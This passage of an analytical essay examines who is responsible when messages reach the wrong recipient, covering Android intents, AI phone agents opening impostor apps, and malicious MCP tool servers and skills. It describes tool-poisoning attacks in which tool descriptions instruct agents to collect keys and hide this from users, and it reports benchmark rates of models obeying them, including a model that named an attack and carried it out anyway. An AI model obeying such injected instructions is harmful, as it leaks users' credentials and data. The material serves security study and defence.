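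One part of IMDb Mobile, a film guide, looked up cinema times and broadcast the results to the part that displayed them, so another app could have sent a false message that there were no showings. Nationwide Bus, an app for Korean cities, broadcast bus information that other apps might have used to work out the user's location. Neither developer wanted outside apps to take part, and both could have named the recipient, a component they had written themselves.

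Even developers who had clearly thought about security made mistakes. Chin and colleagues examined ten popular financial and commercial apps by such developers and found flaws in four. One sent users to a bank's login page by implicit intent, which made a fake page possible. Three connected to a service by using the name of a piece of code as the operation. The ten apps exposed very little, and the researchers found nothing that put users' financial information directly at risk, but they concluded that Android's system was "confusing and tricky to use securely".

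They proposed two changes to Android. First, it would offer every implicit intent to the sender's own components before any other app, and keep the intent inside the app if one of them matched. Second, it would no longer open a component to other apps merely because the component listed an operation. The developer would have to mark the component as public, or it would have to meet one of four other conditions, such as handling one of Android's standard operations.

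Across the 100 apps, the first change would have removed 106 warnings and the second 50. In the 20 apps that the researchers checked by hand, the two together would have removed 7 of the 34 vulnerabilities and 10 of the 16 harmless mistakes, and neither change broke any of those apps. Chin and colleagues kept the proposals cautious so that existing apps would keep working. But these better defaults would still have left developers to fix about four-fifths of the vulnerabilities.

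### Android's changes since then

Google has tightened the rules over several versions of Android. Many of the changes apply only to apps built for the version that introduced them or a later one, so that older apps keep working.

| Version | Change | Apps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Android 5 (2014) | An app must name the service it wants to connect to | Those built for Android 5 or later |
| Android 12 (2021) | Developers must state whether other apps can reach a component that lists operations | Those built for Android 12 or later |
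| Android 14 (2023) | Implicit intents reach only components that are open to other apps | Those built for Android 14 or later |
| Android 16 (2025) | An app can reject messages that don't match its lists | Those whose developers turn the check on |
| Android 18 (announced) | The recipient of a shared file no longer gets automatic access to it | All |

Under the Android 5 rule, an app that tries to connect to a service by implicit intent gets an error (Android Developers, *Android 5.0 Behavior Changes*). Apps built for earlier versions got only a warning, according to the programmer's blog post *Workaround for* (2015).

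Google had to repair its own software first. An earlier change to Android's code added the warning "This will become an error" for some connections of this kind and rewrote part of Android's Bluetooth software. That software had been reaching a service by using the name of a piece of code as the operation, as three of the financial apps had done in 2011. The change appears in a copy of the code kept by e Foundation, which maintains a version of Android. Google's system for purchases inside apps also still relied on implicit intents when Google previewed the ban. CommonsWare's *Dealing with L Deprecations* (2014) suggested that "Google should talk to Google". The habit of using operations as addresses is hard to blame on careless outsiders, because Google designed the system and did the same.

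Changes in Android 12 and 14 dealt with the problem that IMDb Mobile and Nationwide Bus had. Chin and colleagues had wanted Android to use a better rule to decide whether a component was public, but Android 12 made developers declare it explicitly. They had also wanted Android to deliver messages inside an app to the right place automatically. Instead, as Android Developers explains, an app on Android 14 that uses an implicit intent to reach one of its own private components gets an error, and the developer has to name the component. This makes some work for developers, but they will probably notice the error while testing, and the recipient is then explicit in the app's code.

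Android 14 also restricted pending intents, which are messages that one app gives another to send later. A pending intent keeps the permissions of the app that made it, so an unintended app that obtains one can use those permissions, much as in Hardy's story of the compiler. An app built for Android 14 gets an error if it creates a pending intent that other apps can alter and that doesn't specify which app should receive it.

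The check in Android 16 is part of a programme called Safer Intents, whose history shows how hard it is to tighten a default that many apps rely on. Google first aimed the checks at the sending app. John Wu's change to Android's code, *Update enforce intent filter match implementation*, applied them to apps built for Android 15. A later change by Ramachandra, *Enables opt-in strict intent resolution for apps*, stopped enforcing them on the sender and let receiving apps turn them on instead. Google acknowledges on Android Developers that the checks therefore take effect only if developers know about the feature and choose it. It plans to make strict matching the default eventually, but wants to avoid breaking existing apps. Android Developers does not list strict matching among the changes for Android 17.

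Even if every developer turned it on, strict matching would do little to help a sender know who will answer. It rejects messages that name a component but contain a request the component doesn't list, and messages that specify no action. Both rules mainly protect the recipient from unexpected messages.

Google made some other protections automatic. Android 16 guards by default against redirected intents, where one app gets another to pass on a message with the second app's permissions. Developers can opt out, but Google advises doing so only when absolutely necessary (InfoQ, 2025). According to Android Developers, Android 16 also no longer guarantees that broadcasts reach different apps in the order of the priorities those apps set for themselves. Chin and colleagues had described the weakness in this priority system 14 years earlier.

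The change announced for Android 18 limits what a recipient can do. At present, when a user shares a photo, Android automatically lets the app that answers read and alter the file. From Android 18, the sending app will have to grant each permission itself, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, so its developer could allow reading but not alteration. The permission would still go to whichever app answered, so the developer could limit the damage without knowing any more about the recipient than before.

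### Custom addresses and verified links

Apps can also reach one another through deep links, which are addresses that open a particular screen inside an app. The oldest kind starts with a word that the app's developer made up, such as "skype" for Skype. The iPhone uses these addresses too, and Chin and colleagues pointed out that a malicious iPhone app could register another app's word and receive messages meant for that app. iPhone developers were less likely to expose something by accident, because they used these addresses only for messages from outside the app and had a separate method for messages within it.

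Microsoft took the opposite approach with Windows Phone 7, where apps could send messages only to a few trusted programs that came with the phone. Chin and colleagues knew of no security risks from app messages on that system. Senders knew who would answer because only the trusted programs could, but an independent map app could never have received a request.

Android later added a way to check which app was answering while keeping the choice open. An app link is a deep link that uses an ordinary web address, such as one belonging to a bank. The bank publishes a file on its website that identifies its app, and Android compares the file with the app on the phone. If they match, the app can open the bank's links without a menu. The rules of the Android Open Source Project provide for such "authoritative" claims but still require phone makers to let users change which app opens what. Like the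 MCP Registry's check on publishers, this check confirms whose app it is but not how the app will behave.

For some years, hardly any developers completed the check. *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android* (Fang Liu and colleagues, 2017) covered more than 160,000 apps. Of the 8,878 that used app links, only 194, or 2.2%, passed verification. The others had set it up wrongly or not at all. Later research found that attackers could sometimes get around the verification, as Sun, Cai and colleagues mention in their review of the field in *From Tapping to Hopping* (2026).

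The 2.2% figure dates from 2017, when a developer lost little by skipping verification because an unverified app could still appear in the menu. Since Android 12, a web link normally opens in the browser unless the app has passed verification for that website or the user has approved it. Developers who want their links to open in their apps now have a practical reason to complete verification. The share that passes is probably much higher today, but the 2017 measurement can't show by how much.

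Google now uses the same proof for other purposes. Some text messages contain a one-time login code along with the web domain it is for. According to Android Developers, on Android 17 most apps that can read texts but have not verified a connection with that domain must wait three hours to see the message. By then the code has usually expired. The operating system can identify the intended recipient from the domain, and an app can't become that recipient just by claiming to be it.

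### AI agents that operate phones

An AI agent that operates a phone examines the screen, or Android's description of it, and then taps, types and opens apps much as a person would. This weakens one of the safeguards from 2011. Android let the user choose between competing activities, and the user could at least look for a familiar app. An agent operating the phone may make that choice instead.

*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine agents would open an impostor app. Five were research frameworks, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and four were commercial agents that the researchers did not name. In one test, the researchers installed copies of ten widely used apps. Each copy had the real app's name and icon but a different package name, the identifier Android uses to tell apps apart. Three of the frameworks opened the copy in all ten trials. The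 test did not apply to the other two frameworks, and the commercial agents never opened a copy.

The results reversed when the impostors copied identifiers instead of appearances. The researchers replaced WeChat, Google Maps and a clock app with impostors that had the same package names, and all four commercial agents opened them. All four also sent deep links to an impostor that had claimed the address patterns of a food delivery app and a navigation app. The food delivery links contained the user's search terms, and the navigation links contained the start and end of a journey, which could be someone's home and workplace. Neither test fooled the three frameworks that had opened the look-alikes.

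The two groups failed differently because they open apps differently. The frameworks looked for an icon on the screen, while the commercial agents asked Android to open an app by its package name or a link. Each relied on something an impostor can copy, and neither checked who had made the app. The package-name test may overstate the danger somewhat, since the impostors had to replace the real apps. The deep-link test is more troubling because it needed only an app that claimed somebody else's addresses, which is the weakness Chin and colleagues described on the iPhone.

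Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but they may not do much better against an exact copy, because they can't tell the two apps apart by icon or name. Checks outside the model seem more promising. Wu and colleagues changed one of the frameworks, Mobile-Agent-v2, so that it compared each planned action with the underlying structure of the screen and checked the screen again before acting. The look-alikes had fooled it every time, but they no longer did after the change.

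Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, ran seven tests on five open-source agent frameworks, with a malicious app on the phone interfering with what the agent saw or did. Every framework failed at least six. The tests don't show that an agent would pick the wrong app, but part of the cause was already known in 2011. Some of the agents relied on broadcasts that did not prove who had sent them. According to Zhang and colleagues, apps have no dedicated way to receive commands from an agent, so developers of agents use channels that Google built for other purposes, such as finding bugs in apps or helping people with disabilities. The phone's operating system is therefore part of the problem, although the developers still chose a channel without authentication.

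*MobileProbe* (2026), a November study of attacks on phone agents, leaves impostor apps out of its tests because a false name or icon matters only while an agent is choosing and opening an app. That is reasonable for a study of what happens inside apps. But the choice of app is what matters for responsibility, and there is still little evidence about how today's commercial agents make it.

Agents will probably use deep links more, because the links help them complete tasks. Sun and colleagues built an agent called GUI-Hopper that can use a deep link to open a specific screen, such as a list of flights for given dates, and otherwise taps through the app. On 119 tasks on real phones, it succeeded 84% to 89% of the time, depending on model size. Versions that could only tap and type succeeded 70% to 79% of the time.

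To prepare GUI-Hopper, the researchers collected possible links from 26 commercial apps and tried them on real phones. They kept 1,251 that opened a useful screen and call them "verified". Here the word means that a link worked when the researchers tried it, whereas for app links it means that someone proved who owned the address.

The design nevertheless avoids much of the problem. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the command specifies the package name of the app that must open the link, so another app can't receive it merely by claiming the same address. The software then checks whether the expected screen has appeared, because Android can report success even when an app opens the wrong screen. If the check fails, the agent is notified and goes back to tapping. An impostor with the same package name might still get through, and the researchers did not test GUI-Hopper against impostors.

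Because the app and screen that each link should open are recorded in advance, the agent's maker can hardly argue afterwards that it had no way of knowing who would answer. Most of the choice now happens when the maker builds the catalogue rather than when the agent sends a request.

### Developers or defaults

A developer whose message reached the wrong app on Android could usually have prevented it. Explicit intents, which name the recipient, were always available, and most developers in the 2011 survey used them most of the time. Google's current advice on Android Developers still leaves this precaution to developers. It tells them to name the recipient unless the app needs an open choice, and in that case to leave out anything sensitive. A developer who put a password into an implicit intent meant for the app's own use could have named the recipient and had reason to.

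But so many competent developers made this mistake that blaming individuals explains little. Developers of financial apps made it, and so did Google. The requests looked as if they were addressed, and they worked in testing because no hostile app was there to answer them. *Don’t let attackers exploit your Android app via Intents* (2025), a talk at the security conference Hacktivity, told developers that careful checking prevents many attacks, but that preventing others requires the right architecture and support from the platform.

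A survey published in 2011 described the problem and proposed two remedies, which broke none of the 20 apps in a small trial. Google stopped apps from connecting to services by implicit intent in 2014, but messages meant for an app's own components could still leak until Android 14, twelve years after the survey. On the earlier test of foresight and better options, Google's case for keeping that default so long looks weak. Its case for moving slowly on strict matching is better, because that change could break apps that depend on the old behaviour. Acting sooner would not have excused everyone else, because many of the vulnerabilities in the survey would have survived the proposed changes.

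Some senders can't know who will answer. If an app lets people share a photo with any app they like, its developer can't name the recipient without removing the feature. It would be unfair to blame that developer because a user picked a bad app from the menu. But the developer does control what goes into the message, and from Android 18 will also have to decide what the recipient may do with the file. Not knowing who will answer is a reason to send less, and the user's choice of recipient doesn't excuse a developer who sends a whole address book when one phone number would do.

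Makers of phone agents have less excuse than the developers of 2011. They have had years of published warnings that an app's name, icon or address does not prove who made it, and Wu and colleagues showed that a fairly simple check could stop one agent from opening look-alike apps. A maker that lets its agent choose apps without any such check can also hardly argue that the user chose the app, since the user may never have seen the options.

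## Whether the sender can know who will answer: plugins and tool servers

Android matches a request against each app's list of operations and ignores how well an app describes itself. A language model has no such rule and chooses a tool for the request based on text that the suppliers wrote, so a supplier can win more requests by rewording that text without changing what the tool does.

A tool's description can also affect more than the choice of tool. It is in the model's context alongside the user's request, so a dishonest supplier can use it to influence what the agent does with other suppliers' tools. By contrast, an Android app that wrongly receives a message gets only that message.

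### How models choose among similar tools

Many tools do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed the descriptions of 367,174 tools and found 169 entries named "send_email", with 78 different sets of inputs among them. Nearly all of these entries would look to the plumbing firm's agent like a way to send an invoice.

In August and September 2026, the researchers tested how five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba choose between such tools. Each model received an ordinary request and two, three or five tools that differed in only one respect. The inputs usually affected the choice most. If one of two email tools labelled its recipient field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models picked it 1% to 10% of the time. With the label "receiver", they picked it 35% to 51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest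 that "recipient_id" sounds like an account number rather than an email address. The models also tended to prefer tools whose descriptions explained the inputs.

If the tools differed only in their names, the models often picked whichever came first in the list. The choice of supplier can therefore depend on how the host sorts its tools. But when a request involved sending a copy to a second person and only one tool could do this, all five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second.

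An earlier study, *BiasBusters* (2025), found that descriptions were the main cue models used to choose a tool. The two results are compatible, because *BiasBusters* measured the effect of scrambling the text, while Li and colleagues made small, realistic edits. Neither result should reassure a sender much, because a model can judge from a description whether a tool fits the request, but a thief can write exactly the same description as an honest supplier.

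The host can also mistakenly call a different tool from the one the model selected. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, connected the coding application Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called "send_email". Cursor called the tool listed first, whichever one the model selected. Cursor's maker acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

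### Imitation, misleading descriptions and later changes

Imitation works much as it does on phones. The security company Kaspersky warns on its research site, Securelist, that a supplier can give its server a name close to that of a trusted one, and an assistant that searches by name may connect to the wrong server. In June 2026, OSV, a public database of malicious software, listed a package that used the name of the official tool server for the Postgres database without the prefix that identifies the official publisher. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) reports that the package sent details of the user's computer to an outside address as soon as somebody installed it.

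A misleading description can misstate what the tool does, or it can contain instructions to the model unrelated to the tool's job. The host loads every description when it connects to a server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server can influence the model this way before the agent calls any of its tools, and even if the agent never does. Willison also considers this a confused deputy problem, because language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

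Some servers are honest when the user approves them and change later. The supplier may alter the description, the code or both.

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, demonstrated the danger of misleading tool descriptions. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor. In one, the researchers connected a tool described as adding two numbers, but the description also included an instruction for the model to collect private files. The agent read the files, which contained login keys, and passed them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the request did not show the full input, so the user could not see the keys.

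In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The agent then sent emails to the attacker's address, although the user had named a different recipient and the email tool worked properly. Invariant Labs also explained that a supplier could add such text after the user had approved a harmless version.

These were the company's own experiments, so nobody lost anything. They still matter for responsibility because they gave makers of hosts public notice of the problem five months before the first widely reported theft. They also show that a user's click on "approve" can be poor evidence of what the user knew.

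### The impostor Postmark server

That theft closely resembles the plumbing firm's leak. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had published the code for a tool server on GitHub. In September 2025, somebody copied the code and published it under the same name, "postmark-mcp", on npm, a large catalogue of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the copy's publisher a hidden copy of every email.

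Koi's monitoring software detected the change. The model could not have detected it, because the copying happened inside the server. As far as Koi could tell, nothing else in the package had changed, so comparing the old and new descriptions would not have revealed the theft either.

Nobody knows how many emails the developer obtained. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and that it copied between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of them were in active use. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package had 1,643 downloads in total. A single firm can account for many downloads, and some of these downloads were clean versions, so the number of victims may be much lower.

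The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but left installed copies running. Postmark stated that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had never published its server on npm. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email. Nobody appears to have offered the victims compensation.

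Two common signs of trustworthiness, a traceable author and a record of good versions, failed here. Koi reports that the developer was a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. A traceable author may be easier to sue, but that did not prevent the theft. The record of 15 good versions was even weaker evidence than it seemed, because the developer probably built and abused it in less than two weeks. The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

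### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The Postmark case involved a single package, but early in 2026 many more malicious plugins appeared on ClawHub, a marketplace for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw's plugins, called skills, give the agent new abilities or connect it to other services. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used his own OpenClaw assistant to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. SC Media reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February.

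Other companies confirmed the problem. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious. Trend Micro found skills that installed data-stealing software on Macs. The percentages differ partly because the companies examined different sets of skills. They all measure the share of skills that were malicious, not the number of victims or how much anyone lost.

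Unit 42 blames the damage partly on the agent's design. OpenClaw let skills act with the agent's own authority, so a skill could use any account the agent was logged in to. A user who installed a malicious skill for one small task exposed everything else the agent could reach. The agent's designers are therefore partly responsible for the extent of the harm, even though they did not write the malicious skills.

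ClawHub responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). The same article describes a separate audit by the security company Snyk, which found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or other credentials. Snyk treated this as bad design, so these suppliers were probably careless rather than deceitful like the others. A user would have found it hard to tell which kind of supplier had made a skill before installing it.

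### Fake tool servers in 2026

Attackers have also learned to fake the evidence people use to judge a supplier. Straiker describes attackers who copied a genuine tool server for the Oura ring, which tracks its wearer's sleep and health. They created several fake developer accounts, then published a version of the server containing malware, listing the fake accounts as contributors and leaving out the real author. The marketplace MCP Market displayed the malicious copy beside genuine servers.

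Agents can fall for such fakes on their own. The security company Island confirmed about 7,600 malicious repositories (project pages on GitHub) from a long-running operation that had begun to present some of them as skills and tool servers. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. When an agent finds an impostor this way, its deployer decided to let it search but did not choose the supplier.

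*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real attack, attempted in August, that relied on a server changing after it was approved. The server offered to format and summarise text. It behaved normally for the first three calls, then sent the agent new descriptions that told it to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. A short inspection would have found nothing wrong. The person behind the server made 23 requests on GitHub within 74 minutes to add it to other people's projects. When the security company Pillar reviewed the requests, the projects' maintainers had merged none, and Fogel reports no victims. The maintainers had no special tools for spotting the delayed change, but they protected their users by not accepting a stranger's server.

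In the latest confirmed case, which the security company Apiiro reported on 26 November, two servers on GitHub posed as tools for customers of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers installed malware that steals data and replaces a copied payment address with one of the attackers'. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900. Apiiro published no count of victims, and some of the money may have come from other parts of the same operation, which began collecting payments in February.

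The malware started before the agent called any tool, so a request to approve a later call would have come too late. The attack deceived people, not the model. A person had to find the server, download it and tell the agent to use it, and those who did had reasons to think it was popular. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly make. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had endorsed, copied or posted on the repositories, and 1,222 of them appeared to have been mass-produced by the same source. An automated program had made nearly all the recorded changes to the code.

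The attackers remain unidentified, and nobody has answered publicly for these thefts. Apiiro published rules that help companies detect the malware. GitHub did not write the servers, but its search results helped people find them. This is a fairly strong example for those who place responsibility on the routing.

### Genuine suppliers

Customers can know exactly who will answer and still be harmed. Mittwald, a German web hosting company, offered its customers a tool server so that their AI assistants could manage their accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), drawing on Mittwald's own report, describes how an attacker found a flaw in the server, obtained the tokens that kept customers logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. The customers had connected to the right server, run by a company they already paid, and they knew whom to hold responsible.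 Mittwald published an account of the incident and answers to questions about it.

A known supplier can also misuse its position deliberately. In December, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents text that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had sent the text to combat abuse. The motive may have been legitimate, but security researchers usually attribute this method to attackers.

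Some genuine servers are no longer maintained. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install discontinued tool servers they recall from their training data, and that serious flaws in those servers remain unfixed. In these cases, the name is correct and the original author was honest. If an author has publicly retired a server and an agent later installs it without checking, it would be odd to put most of the blame on the author.

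### Surveys of registries

The individual cases do not show how often similar ones could occur. The largest survey, by Li and Gao, covered 67,057 servers in six registries in June and July 2025. Most of the registries link to code on GitHub. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, anyone can register the account name after 90 days and publish a different server at the address the registry still lists.

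Li and Gao found 212 dead links whose account names a stranger could claim. In another 304 cases, the developer had changed account names and GitHub was forwarding visitors from the old name, which a stranger could also claim. Together these 516 servers made up about 1% of the 52,539 in the four registries that rely on links. Li and Gao did not look for actual takeovers. Users would have had little chance of noticing one, because the server's name and address would have stayed the same.

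The survey also covered package names on npm, where developers freely add endings such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". It found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in these endings, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. A user who remembers only the product's name may therefore get a package from any of several suppliers. These packages aren't necessarily impostors, since two people can honestly write a server for the same product.

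Deceptive descriptions were rare in the same survey. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers, most of which were teaching examples or demonstrations, and flaws in the code of 833. In mid-2025, at least, a user was much more likely to encounter a careless supplier than one trying to manipulate the model.

*Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports OX Security's 2026 survey of 15,465 listed servers at 5,095 web hosts. The survey found that 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use them. OX also warns that a server on a supplier's own machine can run different code from what the supplier has published, so even someone who reads the published code carefully may learn nothing about the server. OX wrote the article itself,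 but exaggeration seems unlikely because six is a modest figure.

Nobody seems to have counted how many servers have an author whom a victim could trace. More than 99% of the servers in Li and Gao's four link-based registries were on GitHub and so had an account name, but an account name may not lead to a person. Li and Gao could find no public contact details for several owners whose login tokens had leaked. They reported the leak to the registry, mcp.so, which never replied, although the tokens later disappeared from its pages. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists registries that accept servers without checking who is registering them. The official registry checks that whoever registers a server controls a domain or GitHub account, but the owner's legal identity can still be unknown.

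Servers may also disappear before anyone tries to trace them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) identified about 640 live servers on the public internet in July. Of the 464 servers found in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later. Some may only have been offline or missed by the search. But a victim who discovers a leak after several weeks, as the plumbing firm's customer did, may find no server at the supplier's address.

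### Tests of whether models obey deceptive tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of how often a malicious tool description succeeds once an agent has connected to the server. It used 45 real servers with 353 tools and added a tool whose description contained instructions to misuse one of the genuine tools. An attack counted as successful if the model then generated the harmful call.

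Across 20 settings, which included some models with reasoning switched on and off, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The study's often-repeated figure of 72.8% is the rate for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. The highest refusal rate was below 3%, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instructions. The most successful kind of attack changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of an email.

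Wang and colleagues recorded the models' tool calls but did not execute them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested agents whose calls were executed. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, hid a secret in the agent's files, gave it a harmless task, and checked whether it tried to take the secret or contact the attacker. They combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 ways of building an agent (11 software frameworks and one other method), and ran the tests from 22 to 24 July 2026.

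The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. The rate depended mostly on the model, as these examples show.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 43.7% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 49.7% |

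Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's latest models in the test did far better than its previous generation, which failed 12% to 15% of the time, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it first identified the attack in writing.

The choice of framework made much less difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for hidden instructions. The Pydantic AI framework did better because it rejects two tools with the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, all of which rejected them. They conclude that "no layer of the stack claims ownership of agent security".

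The 22.9% figure counts 2,113 successful attacks, but the researchers confirmed that the secret had reached the attacker's server in 255 of them. Those 255 attacks are about 3% of all valid runs. In most of the other successful attacks, the agent made the harmful call but the test could not confirm a theft, often because the malicious tool only recorded the call and sent nothing on. The share of attacks that would have done real damage therefore lies between about 3% and 23%.

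The rates also depend heavily on the design of the test. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the attacks in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of those in the 2026 study. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a gap that large suggests neither figure would predict its behaviour in a real office. In both studies the researchers had already connected the malicious server, so the results don't indicate how often agents encounter one. Neither study tailored the wording of its attacks to a particular model, as real attackers can.

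*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related system, in which web pages offer tools to an agent. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. The newer models usually resisted somewhat better when an attack relied on misleading wording. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 74% to 59% in one test and from 35% to 17% in another. Where the attack needed only the presence of a malicious tool, it still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Being better at judging language probably doesn't help much when the wording isn't suspicious.

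The impostor Postmark server had the same advantage. Its description was accurate but incomplete, and the agent did what the user wanted. Even a model that never obeyed hidden instructions would have sent every email through it.

### What the sender could have found out

Imitation is usually the easiest deception to discover. Postmark had never published its server on npm, and anyone who looked for it in Postmark's documentation would have had reason to be suspicious. A company that lets its agent handle customers' email can reasonably be expected to check this, or to use a host that does. The company has a much better excuse if a stranger has taken over an abandoned account, because even a careful check would show the right name and address.

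Some senders can claim ignorance of a misleading description more credibly than others. The bookkeeper at the plumbing firm may never have seen the full description, as in Invariant Labs' experiment. The host's maker cannot make that claim, since its software receives the whole text and passes it to the model. It has also had public warnings since April 2025. The model's developer cannot read each description in advance, but the spread from 0.4% to 49.7% suggests that developers have considerable influence over whether a model obeys one.

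A later change to a description also passes through the host, which could compare it with the version the user approved. Changes to code on the supplier's machine do not pass through the host, so if the plumbing firm's supplier began copying invoices there, the firm and the host's maker could truthfully say they did not know.

Even then, they could have known that some servers do this. Thompson's objection to pleading ignorance of a common failure applies more strongly to a host's maker, which can follow security research and sees thousands of servers, than to a bookkeeper who was offered one. A maker that searches an open marketplace for its users should at least tell them when nobody has checked a server it offers.

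## Whether each party in the chain can prove who it is

The plumbing firm could not see what its email server did with the invoices, but it might have found out who ran the server. Proof of identity matters for responsibility because customers can claim compensation only from somebody they can find, and because a company can plausibly deny sending a message if anyone could have sent it in the company's name.

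### Webhooks and shared secrets

Webhooks are the simplest case, since each message has one sender and one receiver. Suppose a payment company posts a message to the plumbing firm's accounting program whenever a customer pays an invoice. Anyone who learns the program's address can post to it too, so a customer could falsely report their own invoice as paid. To prevent this, the payment company and the firm usually agree on a secret, a long random string, when they set up the webhook. Each message then goes through these steps:

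1. The payment company's software writes the message ("Invoice 212 paid") and adds the current time.
2. It combines the secret, the time and the message in a keyed hash, a calculation whose result is a short string called a tag.
3. It sends the time, the message and the tag, but not the secret.
4. The accounting program, which has its own copy of the secret, repeats the calculation with the time and message it received.
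5. If the two tags match and the time is recent, the program records the payment.

The usual keyed hash is HMAC, which applies an ordinary hash function H, such as SHA-256, twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ∥ H((K ⊕ b) ∥ m))

Here K is the secret, m is the time and message together, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ∥ joins them end to end. If the tag came from a single hash, then with many common hash functions an attacker who had one valid tag could add text to the message and work out the new tag without knowing the secret. The second hash prevents this. A matching tag therefore shows that somebody with the secret produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

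Each message includes the time because a thief could copy a genuine message and send it again, and the tag would still match. If the thief changed the time, the tag would no longer match, so the receiver can refuse anything older than, say, five minutes. A copy sent within those five minutes would still pass, so careful receivers also give each message a number and refuse duplicates.

The tag is weak evidence in a dispute. The plumbing firm has the secret too, so it could have produced the tag itself, and a court would have only the firm's word that the payment company sent the message. A digital signature avoids this problem because the sender signs with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign.

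The tag also protects only the receiver. When a tool server posts the firm's data to a webhook, the firm mainly worries about who is receiving it. HTTPS, the encryption that web browsers use, can confirm that the receiver controls the domain in the address, but not which program handles the data there or where the data goes next.

### MCP's authorization rules

A tool server has to check more than a webhook receiver does, because an agent calls it on a user's behalf. MCP had no rules for these checks when it launched in November 2024. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes the rules that each later revision added.

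MCP's March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, the standard that lets one app use somebody's account in another without learning the password. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves the app's request. The server then gives the app an access token, a string the app sends with each call. In June 2025, MCP's designers separated the authorization server from the tool server, so the tool server no longer has to issue tokens or handle logins (Parecki, 2025).

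The June revision also dealt with tokens that work on servers they weren't meant for. Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent uses an email server and an accounting server that both accept tokens from the same authorization server. The email server could present the token it receives to the accounting server and pose as the firm's agent.

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), a standard by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, provides the remedy. The agent's software specifies the tool server's address when it requests a token, and the authorization server writes that address into the token. The accounting server would then reject a token issued for the email server. The email server could still misuse any access the firm had given it directly.

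This protection requires the client to include the tool server's address in its token request, the authorization server to restrict the token to that address, and the tool server to check the restriction. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the address and the check. The client also may not know whether the authorization server restricted the token as requested. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server confirm this in its reply.

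The November 2025 revision addressed confusion about which application is asking for access. The authorization server shows the user the application's name before the user approves access. Under the older method, dynamic registration, an application with no previous relationship to the server could register itself and choose its own name, so an impostor could use the name of a well-known application.

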